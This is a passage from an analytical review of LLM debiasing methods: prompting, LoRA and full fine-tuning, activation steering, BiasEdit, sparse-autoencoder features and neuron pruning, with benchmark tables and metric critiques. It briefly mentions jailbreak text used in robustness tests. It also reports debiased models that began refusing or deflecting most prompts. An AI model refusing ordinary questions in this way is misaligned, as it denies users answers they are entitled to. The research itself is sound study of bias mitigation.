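Xu and colleagues compared the methods on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, where they tested only the prompts. SFT, DPO and the task vectors used 8,497 examples from StereoSet, and Safe RLHF used a general safety dataset. The tests were the 15,678 ambiguous questions in BBQ and the 10,195 conversations in FairMT-Bench, which are designed to draw out bias over five turns. Only the model's last reply in each conversation counts. In one conversation, the user keeps pressing the model to agree that pansexual people are responsible for a certain kind of incident.

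The Bias-Free Score is the percentage of answers that are free of bias. On BBQ, this means

score = 100 × (anti-stereotyped answers + "Unknown" answers) / all answers.

GPT-4o mini sorted the BBQ answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers in every case they checked. These are the scores for two of the models, where higher is better:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ | Llama-3.1-8B, FairMT | deepseek-llm-7b-chat, BBQ | deepseek-llm-7b-chat, FairMT |
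|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 52.4 | 76.8 | 53.9 | 66.6 |
| Warning | 52.6 | 89.2 | 73.7 | 89.4 |
| Revision | 82.7 | 83.0 | 70.1 | 88.4 |
| Question rewriting | 95.5 | 78.8 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8 | 94.4 | 61.9 | 94.7 |
| SFT | 52.1 | 82.1 | 46.3 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 82.5 | 60.8 | 71.2 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 80.6 | 93.9 | 67.3 |
| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 64.8 |

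Across the six smaller models, the prompting methods averaged 78 on BBQ and the training methods 56, compared with 55 for the untreated models. Training therefore achieved almost nothing on average, though the average hides large differences. The task vector improved five of the six models, while Safe RLHF made all four models it was tried on worse. On Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF lowered the score from 81.2 to 47.3, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell from 70% to 0.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward for helpfulness taught the model to pick someone. (The paper gives two figures for SFT on Mistral, 81.2 and 41.2. The higher one fits a second version of the score that the paper also reports.)

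On deepseek-llm-7b-chat, the task vector beat every prompt on BBQ but barely changed the model's bias in conversations. It also lowered accuracy on COPA, a test in which the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 94% to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the deepseek model lost 15 points.

Question rewriting did best with Llama on the short BBQ questions and hardly helped in long conversations. The warning worked well in conversations but didn't help Llama on BBQ. Rewriting a long conversation can change what the user asked. In one case, the user asked why a derogatory term fits Asian people, and the rewritten question was about the stigma that Asian people face. That may be a better question, but the model's answer to it doesn't show how the model would have handled the original.

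The FairMT scores are also less reliable as a measure of bias. Three automatic judges vote on each reply, but only GPT-4o mini checks for bias. The other two check for unsafe or toxic text and can outvote it, so a politely worded stereotype may be scored as unbiased.

Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting works better because models give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training. They also found that prompting became more effective with larger versions of Qwen2.5, while training did not. This makes sense if prompting relies on a model's ability to follow instructions and reason about them.

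### What the score counts as free of bias

A model that always answered "Unknown" would get a Bias-Free Score of 100. So would a model that always chose the anti-stereotyped person, even though it would get every ambiguous question wrong.

The ordinary BBQ bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped answers, so it can also be calculated from the published shares. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below, without SFT because its published shares don't match the second version of the score that the paper reports.

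| Method | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | "Unknown" | BBQ bias score (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 47.6% | 27.8% | 24.6% | 19.8 |
| Warning | 47.4% | 30.5% | 22.1% | 17.0 |
| Revision | 17.3% | 16.4% | 66.2% | 0.9 |
| Question rewriting | 4.5% | 2.4% | 93.1% | 2.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2% | 12.6% | 70.3% | 4.6 |
| DPO | 41.4% | 21.3% | 37.3% | 20.1 |
| Task vector | 17.2% | 10.4% | 72.4% | 6.8 |
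| Safe RLHF | 53.9% | 29.8% | 16.3% | 24.1 |

DPO raised the Bias-Free Score by six points and made the model more accurate, but it didn't reduce the lean toward stereotypes. Stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers both became less common, by about the same amount, and "Unknown" answers replaced them. This can happen because the DPO loss can fall even when both responses in a pair become less likely.

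The revision prompt overcorrected GPT-4o mini, making anti-stereotyped answers more common than stereotyped ones. Stereotyped answers fell from 53% to 21% of the total, while anti-stereotyped answers rose from 27% to 36%. The Bias-Free Score rose from 46.9 to 79.2, even though the model still named someone in more than half of its answers.

The wording of the questions also favours prompting. Standard BBQ offers "Unknown" as one of three options, but BiasFreeBench gave only the two people and told the model to choose one. An untreated model has to disobey that instruction to answer an ambiguous question correctly, while a prompt about avoiding bias gives it a reason to decline. Question rewriting could remove the instruction to choose. *I CAN Debias* tested the same Llama model with a "Can't answer" option, and the untreated model chose it for 76% of ambiguous questions, compared with 25%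 "Unknown" answers in BiasFreeBench. The two studies used different categories of bias, but a gap this large suggests that much of what BiasFreeBench measures is whether a model obeys the instruction to choose a person.

In the published BBQ examples, the prompts also name the relevant kind of bias. For example, a question about a grandfather and his granddaughter comes with a request to avoid age bias, which almost reveals the answer. A company running a chatbot usually wouldn't know in advance which bias a question might trigger.

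Xu and colleagues left out the disambiguated questions because added facts would make the model focus less on its assumptions, and because other bias datasets have no equivalent. But without those questions, there is no way to tell whether a model that answers "Unknown" 93% of the time would still answer when the text makes clear who was late or who needed help. This problem appeared in the early experiments in *I CAN Debias*, where models trained only on ambiguous questions began to refuse too often instead of becoming fairer.

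Finally, the training data was a poor match for the test. The models trained on StereoSet, which has no category for age or disability. Its anti-stereotyped continuations replace one assumption about the physicist with another, without indicating that the text has no information about her. SFT on these examples could change a model's guesses, but could not teach it to stop guessing when the text doesn't contain the answer.

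### Training on the same kind of question

Fine-tuning does much better than prompting when its training examples resemble the test. *I CAN Debias* trained LoRA matrices on one part of BBQ, with equal numbers of ambiguous and disambiguated questions, and tested the models on another part. It compared them with a revision prompt that asks for an unbiased answer. The table shows accuracy on ambiguous questions, then the score on SALAD, a test of fairness in free writing.

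| Model | Untreated | Revision prompt | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 70.9 / 95.9 | 73.3 / 96.9 | 98.1 / 93.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 / 95.2 | 90.3 / 95.1 | 96.6 / 90.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4 / 91.9 | 88.0 / 91.9 | 97.1 / 90.6 |

On BBQ, training did better than prompting on all three models, the reverse of the BiasFreeBench result. Training also did much better when the researchers added jailbreak text, such as a claim that the user is exempt from ethical rules. Accuracy with LoRA stayed between 89% and 92%, while accuracy with the revision prompt was 76% and 77% on the Llama models and 39% on Mistral, which was lower than with no treatment.

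In free writing, though, LoRA made all three models slightly less fair, and the revision prompt had almost no effect. So some of the gain on BBQ probably comes from skill at BBQ questions. But the models improved by 2 to 7 points on a separate test of implicit bias, so they learned something more general as well.

When the researchers used full fine-tuning on the same data, accuracy on BBQ came close to 100%, but performance on general tests dropped to about 30%, compared with around 70% to 75% for the untreated models. Martra and colleagues warn about this kind of damage, which LoRA avoided.

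### Teaching a model to correct itself

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, combined training and prompting. They took five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people and turned each into three steps for a model. In stereotype replacement, for example, the model reads the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders. It identifies the stereotype, explains why it is unfair, and replaces it with the view that leadership depends on skills and experience. The other exercises include imagining someone who defies the stereotype and taking the perspective of the person it targets.

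The researchers can give the model these steps in three ways. Show puts them in the prompt before the question. Train uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on 500 worked examples. Revise has the model answer first, then use the steps to revise its answer.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ, and two tests of gender stereotypes about occupations, WinoBias and WinoGender. For each test, Raj and colleagues measured how far a model was from the score of an unbiased one. Averaging their published scores over the five tests gives these distances, in percentage points:

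| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.1 | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Train | 14.5 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Revise | 7.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Train and Revise | 6.3 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Earlier revision prompt | 10.6 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| Earlier fine-tuning method (PEFT) | 12.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

The last two rows are two of the eleven earlier methods in the paper. Revision guided by the steps beat both on every model. Training on the same steps barely helped by itself, and adding it to revision improved only the smallest model. Guided revision took about twice as long per answer because the model has to respond twice.

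The researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test questions. Guided revision clearly reduced bias in all three models on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, WinoBias and the ambiguous half of BBQ. On the disambiguated half, it made Llama-3.3-70B worse by about two points.

Some of the scores in the paper look like those of the broken models in the pruning studies. With the five exercises and a worked example of each in the prompt, all three models scored exactly 0 on both halves of BBQ. A model that gave the same answer to every question could score 0 too, and the paper would still rank that as a perfect result. The preference-optimisation (DPO) baseline is also an odd choice, because it comes from a paper on "source bias", the tendency of search systems to favour machine-written text. Its poor results here therefore don't show that DPO fails on social bias.

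Tests of free writing are more informative. Raj and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue sentences about how others regarded a person, and a classifier labelled each continuation. The untreated model wrote something negative about a Black person 34.2% of the time and about a white person 11.8% of the time. With the steps in the prompt, these figures fell to 1.0% and 9.0%, so the model was less negative about both groups but now wrote negative continuations more often for white people than for Black people.

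The same happened with gay and straight people. The gap in negative text, averaged over three pairs of groups, was 8.9 points before the treatment and 9.0 after. Guided revision reduced it to 3.3 points, though overall the model wrote about as many negative continuations as before. On sentences about people's jobs, the gap was only 0.3 points before the treatment, and guided revision raised it to 1.7.

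A smaller test used 50 prompts that can lead to hurtful completions, and GPT-5.5 graded the responses. Train and Revise together lowered the average harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale up to 6. But the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, so the model had mostly stopped answering. Guided revision alone left the harm score at 0.76, with much less deflection.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models now process social information differently or have only become better at producing answers that score well. They also didn't test dialogue. In BiasFreeBench, question rewriting helped most models much less in conversations than on BBQ, so results on short questions may not hold in dialogue.

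### Pruning in the same table

None of the eight methods in BiasFreeBench is pruning. Among the eleven earlier methods in *Debias It Yourself*, the closest to pruning is *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, which alters selected neurons while the model runs. It left all three models somewhat further from neutral than no treatment did, at average distances of 16.4, 10.9 and 9.9 points.

Pan and colleagues do compare all three approaches in one table. They ranked eight methods on each bias test, from 1 for the best to 8 for the worst, and averaged the ranks over gender, race and religion. Their table includes CRISPR, which zeroes bias neurons, and a two-stage prompting method from the same 2025 paper that inspired the revision prompt in BiasFreeBench. These are the average ranks for those two and the three fine-tuning methods:

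| Method | Approach | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | Prompting | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| ReGiFT | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| PEFT | Fine-tuning a small added set of weights | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| LFTF | Locating a part, then fine-tuning it | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| CRISPR | Zeroing neurons | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

Prompting and two of the fine-tuning methods ranked about equally well, and zeroing neurons ranked lower. Ranks don't show the size of a difference, but the scores also show prompting ahead of CRISPR, which zeroes neurons. Leaving out disambiguated BBQ, the prompting method came closer to the ideal score in 28 of 36 comparisons. On Qwen3-4B, CRISPR had almost no effect on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, changing no score by more than 0.2 points out of 100. The prompts reduced accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions by 7 to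 10 points, but a developer could leave them off for questions like these.

Disambiguated BBQ scores make up a fifth of each average rank, but there is good reason to leave them out. Pan and colleagues give untreated Llama-3.1-8B a gender score of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. This would mean that nearly every time the model named someone, it went against the stereotype, even when the text supported it. Raj and colleagues got a much more plausible 3 on a scale from −100 to 100 for the same model across all categories.

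These comparisons also test only one pruning method, and none includes FASP or Attention Pruning, the two main methods for removing attention heads. Pan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues and the *I CAN Debias* team each found that their own new method did best overall, and the first two teams share three authors. BiasFreeBench has problems, but it is a more neutral comparison because it doesn't promote its own method.

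All four studies tested some version of asking Llama-3.1-8B to revise its answers to ambiguous BBQ questions. In BiasFreeBench, revision cut stereotyped answers from 47.6% to 17.3%. In *I CAN Debias*, it raised accuracy from 76% to 88%. Pan and colleagues found that it hardly changed the bias score, while Raj and colleagues found that it worsened the score from 7.4 to 11.1. Raj and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of reading what the model wrote, which may explain part of the disagreement. Because results vary this much for one prompting method on one model, no single study can reliably rank prompting, fine-tuning and pruning.

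## What lies between deleting parts and retraining the model?

Pruning a neuron or attention head removes everything it does, and fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Steering and weight editing make smaller changes than either. They take more work than zeroing a neuron, but they can change one thing a component does without removing the whole component.

### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

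Steering relies on the observation that models often represent a concept as a direction in the residual stream. To find a direction for gender, researchers run many contrastive prompt pairs and record the vector h for each prompt at one layer. They subtract the average for the male prompts from the average for the female ones, and divide the result by its length to get v. They can then add a multiple of v to the activations,

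h' = h + c v,

or remove the part of h that lies along v,

h' = h − a (h·v) v.

h·v measures how far this prompt points along v, so the second formula makes a bigger change when the signal is stronger. When a = 1, it removes the signal completely.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this differs from zeroing a neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each writes to its own axis of the residual stream. The model reads two CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. Its vector is (11, −2) for the woman and (5, −10) for the man. The difference, (6, 8), has length 10, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The model represents work experience along a direction at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), and both applicants score 10 on it.

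| Treatment | Woman's vector | Man's vector | Gender signal | Experience signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (11, −2) | (5, −10) | 5 and −5 | 10 and 10 |
| Second neuron zeroed | (11, 0) | (5, 0) | 6.6 and 3 | 8.8 and 4 |
| −5v added | (8, −6) | (2, −14) | 0 and −10 | 10 and 10 |
| Component along v removed | (8, −6) | (8, −6) | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |

Zeroing the second neuron, chosen because its activation differs more between the two CVs, makes the woman seem to have more than twice as much experience as the man, because that neuron also carries some of the information about experience. Adding −5v makes the woman's vector neutral but moves the man's further from neutral, so the gap between them is still 10. Removing the component along v makes the two vectors identical without changing the information about experience.

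Removing v works this well only because the example puts the experience direction at right angles to the gender direction. If the two overlapped, removing v would also remove some of the information about experience.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested this kind of removal on eight open models in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They asked each model which gender a sentence suggested and measured the gap between the probabilities of female and male words. Removing the direction at a single layer cut the average gap from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. The results also depended heavily on how they calculated v. In Llama-3.1-8B, a plain difference of averages left a gap of 0.60, while a version that gave more weight to strongly gendered prompts left 0.32.

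A gap of zero may not be the right target, because many of the sentences stated the person's gender, and a model that can't tell whether a sentence is about a man or a woman has lost some comprehension. A better test in the same paper prompts the model for the job of a person with a given first name. Steering narrowed the gap between male and female names for most of the job titles with the largest gaps, including "nurse" and "software engineer", though the published results are for a model with only 1.8 billion parameters.

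### Hiring decisions where prompts failed

Setting the signal to zero can also be the wrong choice. If the average signal along v is 12 for women and 8 for men, a value of 0 is far from anything the later layers normally receive. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, therefore set it to the midpoint, which would be 10 in this case:

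h' = h − (h·v − b) v,

where b is the midpoint. In early trials, setting the signal to zero left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In one study, models screened real CVs for a job interview, with names that signalled race and gender. With a simple prompt that included an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture brought the bias back, even with the instruction still in the prompt. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever these gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

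Moving the race and gender signals to their midpoints reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. This is some of the best evidence for steering, because it concerns decisions about people instead of stereotypes in test sentences, and the directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts. However, the method requires enough access to the model to change its activations at every token in every layer.

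### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on Mistral 7B

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built their vectors differently. Each pair is one BBQ question with two answers, one less stereotyped than the other, so v points from a stereotyped answer toward a fairer one rather than from one group to another. Adding v makes more sense here, since the aim is to push the model toward fairer answers.

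They made a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias, using 300 pairs per vector. Every prompt began with a request to consider the relevant bias, such as age bias. They subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair, then took the direction that accounted for most of the variation in these differences. In Mistral 7B, activations for the two kinds of answer became easy to separate at about layer 13, so they steered at layers 13 and 14. They chose the strength of each vector on separate validation questions.

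For comparison, they tried a one-sentence instruction to be fair, LoRA fine-tuning on the same BBQ data, and a method they call Self-Debias. Their version has the model write several answers and then asks it whether each one contains social bias, which is not how the original Self-Debias works. These are averages of their published scores, and higher is better throughout:

| Test | Untreated | Fairness prompt | Self-Debias | LoRA | Steering |
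|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| StereoSet ICAT | 70.6 | 67.3 | – | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| CLEAR-Bias, unstereotyped answers | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering did best on seven of the eight kinds of bias in BBQ. The exception was religion, where it scored 58.0%, behind both prompting and LoRA. In one BBQ question, the police stop a car containing David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model has to say who was driving. The unsteered model picked David Li, while the steered one replied that it couldn't answer. Steering also had the best average score on CLEAR-Bias, which adds jailbreak text to its questions.

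The comparison with LoRA is hard to trust. The fine-tuned model scored 27.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and it gained only six points on the kind of question it had trained on. LoRA worked far better on a Mistral model in *I CAN Debias*, which suggests that Siddique and colleagues compared steering with a fine-tuning run that had gone wrong. The 16-point drop on MMLU from one sentence about fairness is also surprising. Siddique and colleagues graded the text the model wrote, so some of that drop could come from refusals or answers in an unexpected format.

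Each vector also handles one kind of bias. In their tests, Siddique and colleagues knew in advance which kind of question the model would get, but a company would have to guess or apply several vectors together. The researchers leave the effect of combining vectors to future work.

Later work has also found that steering outperforms LoRA. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), steering reduced the models' preference for Standard American English by 7% to 21%, compared with 3% to 10% for LoRA, and it performed best on every measure of dialect bias in all six models. But after text in African American English, the steered models continued in the same dialect only 50% to 66% of the time. *CogBias* (2026) looked for bias directions in two models with over 70 billion parameters. Classifiers applied to the activations detected social bias less accurately and less consistently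 than several other kinds of cognitive bias, which they detected almost perfectly. If this pattern holds more widely, a single direction may represent social bias less well than it represents the behaviours that steering researchers usually study.

### Steering only when a classifier detects bias

Adding the same vector to every prompt also changes answers that were already fair. The FairSteer method (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to leave those answers unchanged.

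1. Train a small linear classifier to tell from the activations at one layer whether the model is about to give a biased answer.
2. Compute v from contrastive prompt pairs, as the average activation for the unbiased prompts minus the average for the biased ones.
3. While the model runs, add v if the classifier detects bias. Otherwise, leave the activations unchanged.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests would get a biased answer, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both biased and unbiased cases. It would steer 45 of the 50 biased answers and 95 of the 950 unbiased ones. Most of the steered requests would not have needed steering, but 855 fair answers would stay unchanged, whereas zeroing a neuron in the weights affects all 1,000 requests.

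Li and colleagues tested six models on question answering, on pairs of inputs that differ only in the social group mentioned, and on free writing. They report that FairSteer did better than the other debiasing methods on all three. The BBQ results may be too favourable, because they appear to have trained the classifier on the same BBQ questions used in the test. If so, it could classify those questions correctly without being able to recognise bias in new ones.

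The method doesn't require retraining the language model, but it needs examples of the model's own biased and unbiased answers and access to its activations on every request. The conditional neuron masking in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* shares the advantage of acting only when needed, but it removes whole neurons when it acts.

### Editing weights with a second network

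*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's weights, so the edited model runs without extra code. Small "editor" networks learn which changes to make. The paper's example is the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", where "soft" is the stereotyped word, "determined" is the anti-stereotyped one and "fish" is the meaningless one.

The method first calculates how a small change in each selected weight would affect the model's preference for "soft" over "determined". The editor network takes these gradients as its input and produces a number to add to each weight. Training adjusts the editor, while the original weights stay fixed, to make this total small:

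loss = KL(P'(soft) ‖ P'(determined)) + KL(P'(determined) ‖ P'(soft)) + λ KL(P(fish) ‖ P'(fish)).

P is the original model's predictions on the sentence with that word in the blank, and P' is the edited model's. KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are and is zero when they match. The first two terms push the model to treat the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences alike. The third, which the paper calls the retention loss, penalises changes to the model's predictions on the meaningless sentence.

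BiasEdit changes the last matrix of the MLP, which holds the neurons' down weights, in one to three late layers. Pruning can only set a neuron's contribution to zero, while BiasEdit can slightly change its direction. In tests on several models, editing the first layers damaged language modelling more than editing the last ones.

The table gives the StereoSet results for the two largest models. The ICAT scores follow from the paper's averages.

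| Model and kind of bias | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) | ICAT (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, gender | 72.3 → 49.2 | 95.8 → 82.4 | 53.2 → 81.0 |
| Llama3-8B, race | 65.0 → 53.5 | 92.5 → 80.7 | 64.7 → 75.0 |
| Llama3-8B, religion | 60.9 → 51.1 | 91.3 → 81.3 | 71.5 → 79.5 |
| Mistral-7B, gender | 70.2 → 46.2 | 93.6 → 84.8 | 55.8 → 78.4 |
| Mistral-7B, race | 65.0 → 51.5 | 89.8 → 81.2 | 62.9 → 78.8 |
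| Mistral-7B, religion | 56.1 → 50.4 | 88.9 → 88.8 | 78.0 → 88.1 |

The stereotype scores came much closer to 50 than with any of the four older methods in the paper, apart from one result for race on Mistral. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as little to none, but the language modelling score fell by 10 to 13 points on Llama3-8B, which is not a small drop. The retention loss clearly helps, since GPT2-medium's language modelling score fell by 2 to 9 points with it and by 52 to 62 points without it.

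The bigger problem is that BiasEdit's editor computes each change from a batch of sentences, and in the test these were the test sentences themselves. The researchers apparently then scored the edited model on the same batch. Editing studies often do this to check whether a particular correction worked. But reducing a model's bias on those sentences is much easier than making it fairer on sentences it hasn't seen, so the test gives BiasEdit an advantage over methods such as counterfactual data augmentation.

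A second test replaced the key words with synonyms. The stereotype score moved closer to 50 in eight of twelve comparisons, but Mistral's score got worse for gender (from 48.2 to 58.2) and religion (from 53.5 to 58.2). Llama's three scores after editing match its scores on the original sentences to within 0.01, which looks more like a copying error than a real result.

Training BiasEdit's gender editor for Mistral-7B took about five hours, which is short compared with full fine-tuning. But BiasEdit needs labelled sentence pairs and access to the model's weights and gradients. Xu and colleagues also tested it only on sentence probabilities, so it isn't clear whether the edited models give fairer answers or write fairer text.

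### Sparse autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to split these apart. It turns the model's vector h into a much longer list of numbers, z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc) and ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec,

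where the W and b terms are weights that the autoencoder learns, σ is a simple nonlinear function and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises active entries, so the network has to describe each h with only a few of them. Ideally, each entry, or feature, then stands for one concept.

Each feature j has its own direction d_j in the residual stream. Researchers can add more of that direction, as in ordinary steering, or subtract only the amount z_j that the autoencoder detects in the prompt, which gives h' = h − z_j d_j. If a neuron responds to both race and heart surgery, and the autoencoder has separated the two into different features, researchers can remove the race feature and keep the heart surgery feature.

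Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test on social bias. The researchers turned 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet up and down. General test scores held up fairly well within a moderate range but fell sharply beyond it. Turning up a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced age bias on BBQ by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of BBQ accuracy. Turning another feature, which was active in discussions of gender bias, from the bottom to the top of the moderate range raised gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

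Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the text in which the feature is active, which may not match its effect on the output. Martra and colleagues' neuron scores have the same weakness, and splitting neurons into cleaner concepts doesn't solve it.

SHIFT, another method from 2024, removes gender-related features from a classifier trained on biased data. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the original test was too simple, and that removing features for specific words, rather than for a broader concept of gender, could be enough to pass it.

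Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, using ready-made autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models to look for features that predict a patient's race from hospital notes. The most predictive feature was active on "African American", but also on cocaine use and incarceration. When they turned it up, the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

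Removing the feature worked well on a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and zeroing the feature lowered it to 46%. They treat a lower share as better but don't say what the right share would be. They also ran the model on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations, which are never an exact copy of the originals, and some of the change may come from that mismatch.

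On more realistic tasks, such as judging from clinical notes whether a patient is at risk of a condition, zeroing up to nine race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. It slightly narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in two of five tasks and had no effect on it in the other three. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks and overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in long clinical notes, the model mixes race with medical concepts in a way that a few features can't capture.

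*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found a similar split in mortgage decisions. Steering along a race direction changed the decisions, so the model was using the information, but no autoencoder features stood out as related to race. The researchers conclude that the information may be spread over many features. That would be a problem for pruning too, since information that isn't captured by a few purpose-built features is unlikely to be confined to a few neurons.

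Using features also takes the most preparation of any method here. Someone has to train an autoencoder for the specific model and layer, which takes a lot of computing power, and then check what each feature means in the setting where it will be used. In one of the Gemma autoencoders, a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" also responded to heart valve replacements.

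## Does a fix for one setting or one kind of bias carry over to others?

A developer who removes biased components wants the model to treat people more equally even in situations nobody tested. Two teams concluded that fixes carry over badly. Ma and colleagues checked whether neurons found with one kind of request for advice also matter for another, and Chand and colleagues treated models for one kind of bias and then measured three others. With Attention Pruning, however, cutting heads to reduce gender bias also lowered every other bias score its developers measured.

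### Asking for a price

In the main prompt of Ma and colleagues' study, a user asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct what to offer a seller with a name such as Hunter Becker or Jamal Washington. The researchers tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest gaps in suggested offers between Black and white names, including a car, a piano and a bicycle. They collected 6,400 answers per product, so chance had little effect on which ones they kept, but the model's price advice is probably less biased in general than it is for these ten.

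Nine more prompts cover three other settings:

- **Activities:** how many hours a week to budget for a named person's skiing, bird watching or pottery.
- **Services:** what hourly rate in dollars to propose for a named person's medical care, personal chef or tax preparation.
- **Finance:** what percentage of income a named person should save each month for stocks, private school tuition or childcare.

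Every answer is a number, so the researchers don't need a judge to decide whether an answer is biased. Relying on a judge was a weak point of the DiffHeads study. But a gap is easier to interpret in some settings than in others. A low offer costs the seller money, while it is hard to say who loses if the model budgets fewer hours of pottery for Jamal than for Hunter.

To compare dollars, hours and percentages, they use the standardised mean difference:

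SMD = (mean for Black names − mean for white names) / pooled standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically fall from their group's average. The pooled version combines the standard deviations of the two groups. If the offers for a bicycle average $180 for Black sellers and $200 for white sellers, with a pooled standard deviation of $34, the SMD is (180 − 200)/34, or −0.59.

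This was also the average for the ten products before any pruning. If the offers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen offer to a Black seller would be lower than one to a white seller about 66% of the time.

An SMD can also shrink because the answers vary more. If the $20 gap stayed the same but the standard deviation grew from $34 to $54, the SMD would go from −0.59 to −0.37. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one set of answers would have to shift to match the other and doesn't divide by the spread. They found the same trends.

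### Which neurons they removed

For each prompt, they score neuron n by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights and adding up the results over the tokens:

S_n = Σ a_t,n × W_n,

where a_t,n is the neuron's activation at token t and W_n is its weights. A high score means that the neuron contributes a lot to its layer's output. It doesn't show whether that contribution raises or lowers the price.

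The method averages each neuron's scores separately over the Black names and the white names, then ranks the neurons by each average. It zeroes every neuron that is in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for white names.

In an invented network with 20 neurons, the top 40% is the first eight and the top 35% is the first seven. These are four of the 20:

| Neuron | Rank for Black names | Rank for white names | Removed? |
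|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 7 | No |
| D | 12 | 3 | No |

The method is meant to find neurons like A, which matter much more for Black names. It keeps D by design, because D matters more for white names. But it also removes B, which ranks the same for both groups, and keeps C, which ranks six places higher for Black names.

The method removes B because the two cut-offs differ. Even if the two rankings were identical, it would remove every neuron between the 35% and 40% marks, so it always removes at least 5% of the neurons. That is over 300 times the share that Martra and colleagues zeroed in their 20-neuron cuts, and an unknown number of the removed neurons have nothing to do with race.

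The rule for attention heads is even less selective. A head's score is the highest attention weight that any later token gives to the name. The researchers remove heads that are among the top 40 for Black names but not among the top 5 for white names. This always removes at least 35 heads, including any that rank between sixth and 40th on both lists. The rule mostly selects heads that attend to names, whether or not they respond differently to Black and white names.

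### Three tests of the same idea

Ma and colleagues then tested three versions of the cut on the ten products, each based on different prompts:

1. The prompt-specific cut uses the neurons found with the same product. For the bicycle, these are the neurons found with the bicycle prompt.
2. The within-context cut uses only neurons that appear on the lists for all nine other products.
3. The cross-context cut uses only neurons that appear on the lists for all nine prompts about activities, services and finance.

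The table gives the average SMD, where 0 means no gap.

| Cut | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Prompt-specific | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Within-context | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Cross-context | −0.37 | −0.57 |

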